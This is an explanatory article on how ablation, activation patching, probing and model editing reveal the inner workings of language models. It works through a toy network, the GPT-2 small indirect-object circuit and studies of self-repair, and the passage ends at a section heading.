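# What ablation, restoration, probing and editing can show about the inside of a language model

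## The four tests and what each measures

Ablation, restoration, probing and editing are methods for finding out how a language model produces its answers. When a researcher suspects that some part of a model holds a fact, they can use ablation, which means removing the part and seeing whether the answer changes. In restoration, they disturb the model and then put the part's normal signal back. In probing, they train a separate classifier to read the fact out of the part. In editing, they alter the model so that it gives a different answer. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a model produce its behaviour.

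Ablation gives a loss of score, restoration a fraction recovered, probing an accuracy, and editing a success rate. Papers often draw broader conclusions from these numbers, such as that the model "stores" a fact in a certain layer. Whether a number supports such a conclusion depends on what the method measures, which in turn depends on a few details of the architecture.

### The parts of a language model

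A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and assigns a score to every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In GPT-type models, each layer has two parts. The first is a set of several attention heads that work side by side, each moving information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of simple units, or neurons, that processes each position separately.

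The residual stream, a running vector at each token position, connects the layers. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series from researchers at Anthropic, describes attention and MLP layers as taking their input from this stream and adding their output back to it. Because these outputs accumulate, a late attention head can use information from an early layer, and two components far apart can add the same information. This causes much of the difficulty in the four tests. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

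A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt. An edit changes weights, so it can affect every later prompt, while ablation, restoration and probing usually work on activations. "Component" here means any part that a researcher intervenes on: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' values.

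Three of the tests also need a measure of behaviour, usually the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", where the logit difference could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Subtracting cancels whatever raises both scores equally, such as the model's general tendency to name a city. The logit difference also suits the residual stream, because each component adds its output to a sum. Probabilities change less evenly, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

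The logit difference can also mislead because it rises whether the right answer's logit increases or the wrong answer's decreases. If a disturbed model strongly favours the wrong answer, any further damage that pushes it towards random guessing looks like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately.

### Four formulas

Ablation replaces a component's activation with some other value, lets the rest of the network run on, and compares the result with the normal run:

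ablation effect = logit difference in the normal run − logit difference in the ablated run

Researchers average the effect of an ablation over many prompts. The result depends on the replacement value they choose. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning for the network. If a neuron's activation is near 5 on all ordinary text, zero is abnormal, and the damage may come from that abnormality rather than from lost information. Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a dataset, which preserves its usual level and removes only what varies between prompts. Resample ablation inserts the component's activation from another prompt.

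Resample ablation can be precise if the second prompt is well chosen. Heimersheim and Nanda insert activations from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum prompt, which shows where the model handles the landmark. Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where it handles the language of the prompt. In every case, the result shows that the behaviour depends on the component for the prompts and replacement value used.

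A researcher can make the same ablation in the weights. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that deleting a component's contribution from its output weights gives the same values everywhere in the network as deleting it from the component's activation during the run, as long as only one component changes.

Restoration works in the opposite direction and needs three runs. The researcher first runs the normal prompt and saves the activations. They then run a corrupted prompt, one altered so that the model no longer gives the original answer. Finally they run the corrupted prompt again and copy the saved activation of one component into it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines the patched run in this way and lets the copied part be a set of heads, neurons, paths or places in the residual stream. The result is a fraction:

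fraction restored = (logit difference in the patched run − logit difference in the corrupted run) ÷ (logit difference in the normal run − logit difference in the corrupted run)

A value of 0 means that the copied activation changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the behaviour. Some attention heads consistently make the right answer less likely, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, so the fraction can exceed 1 when an experiment restores only the helpful heads.

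Patching means copying an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying from the normal run to the corrupted run "denoising" and the reverse "noising", so restoration is denoising and resample ablation is noising. Causal tracing, the version of restoration introduced with the editing method ROME, corrupts the prompt with random noise. In the terms of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), ablation and restoration are both hard interventions, which replace the rule that normally computes a variable with a constant. They differ in which constant they use and which run receives it.

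A probe leaves the network as it is. The researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text with the variable of interest, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a vector of learned weights, adds a constant, and chooses a label according to the result. The score comes from examples that the probe did not see in training:

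probe accuracy = held-out examples that the probe labels correctly ÷ all held-out examples

A probe's accuracy measures decodability, or how well the probe can predict the variable from the activation. It must be compared with a baseline, because an accuracy of 90% means little if nine texts in ten carry the same label.

For an edit, the researcher changes some weights so that the model gives a new answer in place of an old one, and then puts questions to the edited model:

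edit success = test prompts on which the edited model scores the new answer above the old one ÷ all test prompts

Some stricter definitions require the new answer to score higher than every other token. The choice of test prompts matters more. They may use only the wording used for the edit, or they may include paraphrases and related questions.

### Observing and intervening

Unlike the other three tests, probing only observes the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base a scheme for judging interpretability claims on this difference. They borrow the scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels. The first level, association, is about whether two things go together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing one changes the other. The third, the counterfactual, is about whether a case that has already happened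 would have come out differently if something in it had been different. Evidence from one level is not enough to support a claim at the next.

Joshi and colleagues' example of association is a probe for sentiment. Suppose that a linear classifier reads the activations of layer 12 and tells positive from negative texts with 92% accuracy. This shows that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that the model represents sentiment there or that layer 12 computes it. An earlier layer might encode some other property that influences both the activations of layer 12 and the model's answer, and the probe would score just as well. Probes can also reach the same accuracy along many different directions, so the accuracy does not identify a direction that the model uses. Joshi and colleagues cite two older experiments. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that probes can fit randomly assigned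 labels, and Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that a probe's accuracy on a property did not track the property's importance for the model's task.

One intervention test uses the prompt "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", where the expected continuation is "John". A second prompt has the names swapped. The researcher copies the activation of head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero) from the second run into the first and checks whether the output moves from "John" towards "Mary". If it does, intervening on this head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions. The result does not show whether other heads could have the same effect, or whether the effect would hold for other prompts of the same kind.

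In the counterfactual example, the model has already completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what that same run would have produced if layer 5 had held the activation from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure has three steps: infer from the observed run everything else that determined its outcome, change the one variable, and compute the new outcome with the rest held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching carries out only the second step, and most counterfactual claims in the field are really claims about interventions.

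This last verdict seems too strict for statements about activations. A transformer with a fixed prompt and fixed weights is deterministic, and Geiger and colleagues note that such an acyclic model has exactly one solution. There are therefore no hidden circumstances to infer. A researcher who reruns the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation in layer 5 learns what the original run would have produced with that activation. Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger for claims about concepts, because the two activations differ in many respects and the rerun does not show that "location" was the one that mattered.

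Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often papers claim more than their methods support. They sorted 186 claims from 50 papers by level and judged that the wording of 53.5% could suggest a higher level than the method reached, or 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused. Language models did most of the sorting. When seven models repeated it, they agreed only moderately on the size of the gap between wording and method (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), so these percentages are rough estimates.

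In this scheme, probing is at the level of association, while ablation, restoration and editing are at the level of intervention. But the three interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, as a small example shows.

### One toy network, four tests

Let x be a piece of information that equals 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted run. Three units, h1, h2 and h3, each copy x. An output unit adds h1 and h2. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the logit difference is +1 and the answer is right; otherwise the difference is −1 and the answer is wrong. Nothing in the network takes h3 as input.

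The threshold can be 0.5 or 1.5. Both versions of the network answer correctly in the normal run, where the sum is 2, and wrongly in the corrupted run, where it is 0. They differ internally, because either copy of x is enough for the right answer at 0.5, while both are needed at 1.5.

The edit requires one more input, w, which equals 1 for wording A of the question and 0 for wording B. Before the edit, w is not connected to the output unit. The edit connects them with a weight of −2, so the output unit now compares h1 + h2 − 2w with the threshold.

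| Test | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate h1 (set it to 0 in the normal run) | Sum 1, still right; ablation effect 0 | Sum 1, wrong; ablation effect 2 |
| Ablate h1 and h2 together | Sum 0, wrong; ablation effect 2 | Sum 0, wrong; ablation effect 2 |
| Restore h1 in the corrupted run | Sum 1, right; fraction restored 1 | Sum 1, still wrong; fraction restored 0 |
| Restore h1 and h2 together | Sum 2, right; fraction restored 1 | Sum 2, right; fraction restored 1 |
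| Ablate h3, or restore it | Ablation effect 0; fraction restored 0 | Ablation effect 0; fraction restored 0 |
| Probe for x on h3 | Accuracy 100% | Accuracy 100% |
| Edit, question in wording A | Sum 0, new answer; edit success 100% | Sum 0, new answer; edit success 100% |
| Edit, question in wording B | Sum 2, old answer; edit success 0% | Sum 2, old answer; edit success 0% |

At threshold 1.5, ablating h1 destroys the answer, which shows that the answer depends on h1. It does not show exclusive storage, meaning that x is in h1 and nowhere else in the model. Exclusive storage is false in this network, because h2 and h3 still equal 1 in the ablated run and so still carry x.

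At threshold 0.5, ablating h1 alone has no effect, and neither does ablating h3 alone. A researcher who ablates units one at a time would therefore wrongly dismiss h1 along with h3, even though h1 supplies half the sum in every normal run and h3 supplies nothing. Restoration distinguishes the two, giving a fraction of 1 for h1 and 0 for h3. Ablating the units in pairs also distinguishes them, because the answer falls when h1 and h2 are ablated together but not when h1 and h3 are.

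The probe scores 100% on h3 at either threshold, and it would score the same on h1 and h2. Its accuracy depends on whether x is present in the unit, not on what the model does with it afterwards. In h3, the information is not used, meaning that the model's later computation does not depend on that information.

After the edit, h1 and h2 still equal 1, but the network gives the new answer. The edit left the old information in place and added a competing pathway to the output. This pathway outweighs the old one only in wording A, so the old answer returns in wording B. A researcher who tested only wording A would report complete success. Joshi and colleagues list edits that revert on paraphrases among the failures that researchers have observed in practice.

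The toy also shows that ablating the same component on the same prompt can give different results depending on the replacement value. Suppose x equals 1 in three-quarters of a dataset, so the mean of h1 is 0.75. At threshold 1.5, mean ablation of h1 leaves a sum of 1.75, which preserves the answer, whereas zero ablation leaves a sum of 1, which changes it.

The results also depend on what the researcher measures. If the researcher recorded the sum instead of the answer, ablating h1 would lower it from 2 to 1 and restoring h1 would recover half of it, whatever the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such graded measures for exploration, because a right-or-wrong score can hide a component that contributes without changing the outcome. The sum shows that h1 contributes at threshold 0.5, but only the answer shows whether the network needs one copy or two.

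### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore one. Ablating h1 leaves every other unit at its normal value, so it shows whether the rest of the network can produce the behaviour without h1. Restoration shows whether returning h1 to its normal value is enough to bring the behaviour back while every other unit keeps its corrupted value.

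For this reason, neither result implies the other. At threshold 0.5, h1 is sufficient but not necessary, because h2 can replace it. At threshold 1.5, it is necessary but not sufficient, because it needs h2 as well. Heimersheim and Nanda present the same two cases as an OR gate and an AND gate. A component can also fail both tests and still contribute to the answer. If the output unit also added h3 and kept the threshold of 1.5, ablating any one of the three units would leave a sum of 2 and a right answer, while restoring any one would give a sum of 1 and a wrong answer.

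Restoration shows that a component is sufficient only in a limited sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, but the test it prescribes, restoration, leaves the whole network running. The restored activation also depends on all the earlier steps that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, even though the head and both words are necessary, because the neuron's activation was saved from a run in which the earlier steps worked normally. Full restoration therefore shows that the information passes through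 a component, but not that it begins there or that earlier components play no part.

Ablation also supports only a limited sense of "necessary". Joshi and colleagues treat strict necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, and they call testing in both directions one practical step towards it. An average ablation effect over a set of prompts establishes less than that, because the average can be the same whether a component is decisive for a few prompts and irrelevant to the rest or has a small effect on all of them.

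Both kinds of gate seem to occur in trained models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for them in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task similar to the one with Mary and John. They sorted the connections between components by which test detects them. A connection that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate, and one that both detect makes an independent, additive contribution. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the probabilities about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one changed them very little, and for additive connections, removing the second added considerably to the change.

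This agrees with the theory, but some agreement was to be expected because the removals are much the same sort of intervention as those that produced the sorting. More independent evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' comparison of their gates with the roles that earlier research had assigned to the model's heads. The OR gates drew almost exclusively on components with the same role, while the AND gates typically combined components with different roles. One would expect to find duplicated heads behind an OR gate. Some of these heads contribute only after a researcher has ablated the usual ones, a form of self-repair that makes the ablated heads look less important than they are.

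Redundancy behind a threshold is one reason patching and ablation disagree. Khemais considers another case, in which components simply add their contributions to a score, where a positive score means answer A and a negative score means answer B. In the smallest example, two components each contribute 1 on the first prompt and −½ on the second, so the prompts score 2 and −1. If a researcher copies either component's value from the first prompt into the second, the second prompt's score becomes 1 − ½ = ½ and the answer flips from B to A. If they delete either component on the second prompt instead, the score becomes −½ and the answer stays B.

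Here the surroundings are identical in the two experiments, and the results differ because the replacement values do. Patching moves the score by the difference between the component's values on the two prompts, or 1½. Zero ablation moves it by the component's own value on one prompt, or ½. Khemais proves that neither quantity sets a limit on the other. The proof assumes that deleting one component leaves the others unchanged. This is not generally true of attention heads, because their output is part of the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais derives a correction for that case and tests the theory on small transformers with artificial tasks.

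Even a study that tests both sufficiency and necessity has to choose which behaviour to measure. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests sufficiency by adding selected features to neutral inputs, and necessity by removing them from inputs where a relation between words is already present. Both scores come from a probe's prediction of the relation, so they show which features the probe needs, but not whether the model's own answers depend on those features.

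## Removing the heads that name the answer in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of a behaviour surviving an ablation comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which parts of GPT-2 small perform this task. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, it gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

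### How the heads find the name

A model can solve the task by collecting the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together carry out these steps.

The first steps happen at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and add a signal to the residual stream that the name is repeated. Induction heads produce a similar signal less directly. Previous-token heads record at the word "went" that the word before it was "John", and this record causes the induction heads to attend from the second "John" to "went".

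The next steps happen at the last word, "to", where the model predicts what follows. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy the signal to the last position. Name mover heads attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The signal makes the name mover heads attend less to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

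Negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues suggest this may protect the model against confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads have little effect on the answer in a normal run.

| Class | Heads (layer.head) | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that "John" is a repetition |
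| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal, using the mark |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter mainly after the name movers are gone |

### Knocking out the name movers

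Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, a form of patching that isolates one route through the network. They replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. They kept every other attention head's output at its normal value, so the change in the logit difference reflected the patched head's own contribution to the answer. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 made the largest positive contributions.

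The researchers then ablated all three heads at once and let the rest of the network respond. The logit difference fell by only 5%, about 0.18 out of 3.56.

Path patching on the ablated model showed that the main contributors to the remaining score were now several heads that had contributed only slightly before. The negative name movers lowered the score less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now raised it. Wang and colleagues picked the eight contributors that had no other known role and an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

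Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by 0.28, about 11% of its original value of 2.57.

The three heads are the largest direct source of the right answer in the normal run, though a researcher who saw only these losses might conclude that they hardly matter. Some of the components that replace them seem to start contributing only after the ablation, unlike the two interchangeable units in the toy network, which both worked all the time. The question is what makes these components start.

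### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

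McGrath and colleagues measured two effects of each layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers ablate the layer, using activations from 15 other prompts, and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disturb later layers that rely on its output.

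In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation for its loss explained 92% of the variation between prompts.

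These experiments removed whole layers on one type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead. They ran Pythia-1B, an openly available model, on a million tokens of its training data and repeated the measurement on other models. Their definition is

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

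If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain self-repair, and they identified two that explain part of it.

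One is LayerNorm, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before it computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, and no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

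As an invented example, if the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They offer this only as a rough indication, because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

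The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Some neurons in late MLP layers respond to a head's output by partly cancelling it. If the head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

A few neurons can account for much of this repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet the single strongest repairing neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

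With anti-erasure, a small ablation effect can accurately measure how much the answer depended on the head. In the example, the head's signal contributed a net 0.3 to the answer after the neuron responded to it, which is the loss measured by the ablation. The direct effect of 1 overstates this dependence. If a backup starts working only after the ablation, the measured loss understates what the head did in the normal run. We cannot distinguish the two cases from the total loss alone.

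### The dose scale and the choice of replacement value

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that something like anti-erasure is the main explanation for self-repair. In their account, later components oppose an earlier one all the time, and ablating the earlier one makes this visible by removing the signal they oppose. A single ablation cannot test this because it provides only two states of the model to compare, so Ahmad and colleagues change the signal in steps.

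To define the steps, they use pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differs only in the attribute it asserts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that the midpoint is 4. The dose, written λ (lambda), places any inserted value on a scale:

λ = 2 × (midpoint − inserted value) ÷ (value on the partner prompt − value on this prompt)

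A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the partner prompt. At a dose of 0, the neuron takes the midpoint of those two values on both prompts, so its value no longer distinguishes them.

The common ablations can also be measured as doses on this scale. Zero ablation of the example neuron gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes further than swapping in the value from the false one. On the false statement it gives +2, so an ablation meant to remove the signal makes it stronger than normal. Mean ablation, which sets the neuron to its average activation of 4, gives a dose of 0 on both statements. But in another pair, where the neuron's values are 5.2 and 4.8, the same average gives a dose of −5 on the first statement. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in absolute size.

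The effect of resample ablation depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. A prompt with the same answer gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while a prompt with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal. An average over random replacements therefore mixes these two interventions.

For the GPT-2 name movers, mean ablation is typically close to dose 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of sentence pairs for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Doses are also harder to assign to whole heads than to neurons. Any replacement for a neuron's activation lies somewhere on the scale because the activation is one number, but a head writes a vector, and zero or an average may not lie on the line between its vectors for two prompts. Assigning a dose to such a replacement requires assuming that later components respond linearly.

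Wang and colleagues used averages because they found zero ablation noisy, and the dose scale gives another reason for that choice. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that the ablation removed information about the names but kept the grammar.

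Rescaling also depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda compared three ablations of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The residual stream became smaller on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes increased the model's score for the right token, even though the head had contributed positively to that score. In this model, no attention head or MLP layer comes after the last attention layer, so only the rescaling could have caused the increase.

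### One rule for the normal and the ablated run

Ahmad and colleagues measured what happens to later components as the dose changes. They tested four models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on true and false statements, using between 478 and 598 pairs per model in the main experiment. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the dose on these neurons and recorded the contribution E of each later direction in activation space, most of these directions being the outputs of single neurons. The contribution is the part of the logit difference that disappears when the direction takes the value it has on the partner statement. Between doses of −1 and +1, it approximately followed a straight line:

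E = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the direction contributes independently of the dosed neurons. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction passes on those neurons' signal, and with which sign. A direction is a relay if its slope is positive and a counterweight if its slope is negative, since it then opposes the signal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that own is 0.5 and γ is −1. In the normal run, λ is 1 and the direction contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. When an ablation reduces λ to 0, the direction contributes +0.5. A researcher who compares the two runs sees a repair of 1.0, although the same rule produces both contributions.

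Of the 81 directions that the dosed neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13 directions, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the rule on the indirect-object circuit. They dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9, using 300 pairs of sentences with the names swapped, and measured the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that this could affect. Seven followed the rule, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest slope was −0.13. Most of the compensation they measured in this circuit therefore comes from head 10.7, which suppresses less when the name movers give it less to suppress.

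### Does anything new switch on?

On this account, the apparent backup was already active before the ablation. If a component switched on in response to the ablation, its contribution would stay flat as the dose fell and then rise at some threshold. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. For the true-or-false task, the typical error was 9% of a direction's range, which is evidence against an abrupt switch in most of these directions.

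It is weaker evidence for a straight line. The new doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve should predict well, and a slightly curved quadratic had about one-sixth of the line's squared error, by the paper's measure. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the rule no longer held.

The selection of directions limits the claim further. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose most promoted or suppressed words include words for truth or falsity. This makes each direction easy to interpret but leaves out components whose output can't be read this way. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore describes this selection, not the models in general. All the directions also come from one task, with the answer read from a single token.

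The GPT-2 experiment is a fairer test, because other researchers had already chosen the task and most of the heads. Of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues listed, four follow the rule (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9), with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the dosed heads, so the experiment could not reach them. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response, although they are among the four that most resemble name movers. Ahmad and colleagues also report that all ten reachable heads pass, rather than seven, when the baseline is defined as it was for the true-or-false task.

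The flat responses of heads 10.1 and 10.6 may come from the experiment's design. A dose changes only what differs between the two sentences and leaves in place whatever the name movers write on both. Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads respond to a signal that a name still has to be moved, and that the name movers normally cancel this signal. As evidence, they report that backup heads begin to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers receive. The signal would be much the same in both sentences of a pair, so a head that responded to it could look flat in the dose experiment and still become active when an ablation removed the name movers' output. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that activate only under ablation.

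Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair comes from weaker suppression. They ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and the rest of the network made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and rescaling for 0.14. The suppressing heads subtracted only 0.41 logits in the normal run, so even ending their suppression completely could not have produced the whole repair.

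This does not refute the straight-line rule, because a head can follow it and still look inactive. With own at 0.5 and γ at −0.5, a head contributes nothing in the normal run and 0.5 at a dose of 0. Ablating it in the intact model would show no effect, whether we call it a dormant backup or a counterweight whose two terms happen to cancel. Settling the matter would probably require measuring each backup head at many doses, including doses of the signal that both sentences share. For now, the dose account explains the behaviour of head 10.7 well but only partly explains that of the backup heads.

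### Ablating heads together

Joint ablation can find backups whichever description is right. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers together with the eight backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. The same effect appeared in the toy network, where either unit could make up for the loss of the other.

It is hard to know which heads to ablate together, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a group already known to be important. They measure the effect of ablating each other head twice, once with the known group present and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A backup head has a much larger effect when the group is removed, while an irrelevant head has little effect either way.

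With the name movers as the known group, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by single ablations in the intact model reached 60%, and the best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%.

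Some of this success follows from how Wang and colleagues defined the backups, by their contribution after the name movers were removed. A measure closer to that procedure reached 97%. These figures show that the method recovers a known group, but not that the group is complete. Gong and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on the old labels. When they removed the name movers while holding the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, so these heads account for much of the repair.

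Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the full model and from the circuit alone. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the logit difference should have fallen by about the same amount in both. It did when they removed random groups of heads or whole classes. But a step-by-step search for the worst case found groups whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. So heads outside the circuit can affect the task once certain heads inside it are missing.

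The same problem occurs with the MLP layers on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed the task well after they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but could no longer perform it after they removed all the later layers together. A small effect from a single ablation therefore does not show that a component is irrelevant.

This understatement also varies in size between models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that each removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the other components made up slightly more than the whole loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, 0.38 logits remained lost. Two heads that contribute equally in a normal run could therefore receive very different ablation scores because their models differ in size.

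### Large effects and shared information

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all four S-inhibition heads with the output the same heads gave on altered sentences. When the replacement carried the wrong position for the first "John" and the wrong repeated name, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now led by almost as much as "Mary" had. Reversing the position alone lowered the difference from 3.55 to −0.99.

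Information about the repeated name's position passes through the duplicate-token and induction heads, then through the four S-inhibition heads, on its way to the name movers. When the researchers altered this position signal in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads. Each group therefore looks decisive when tested separately, but neither is the only place where the model stores the position.

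The first MLP layer was the only MLP layer whose removal alone did serious damage. But every later layer receives this layer's output through the residual stream, so removing it could disrupt the task even if it held nothing specific to the two names.

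## Removing one fact for one kind of question

An ablation is easier to interpret when it destroys one behaviour and spares closely related ones. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a model stores each fact in one place and retrieves it from there for every kind of question, as a database does. They looked for ablations that make a model fail on a single fact in a single question format. For example, a model might no longer be able to answer "What is the capital city of France?" but still pick Paris from a list.

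The facts come from five datasets: capitals, official languages, the countries where landmarks are located, company headquarters, and the instruments musicians play. The formats include open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, multiple choice where the model has to pick the wrong answer, and true-or-false statements. Some datasets also have two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country that contains this landmark?"

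### Three criteria for a mask

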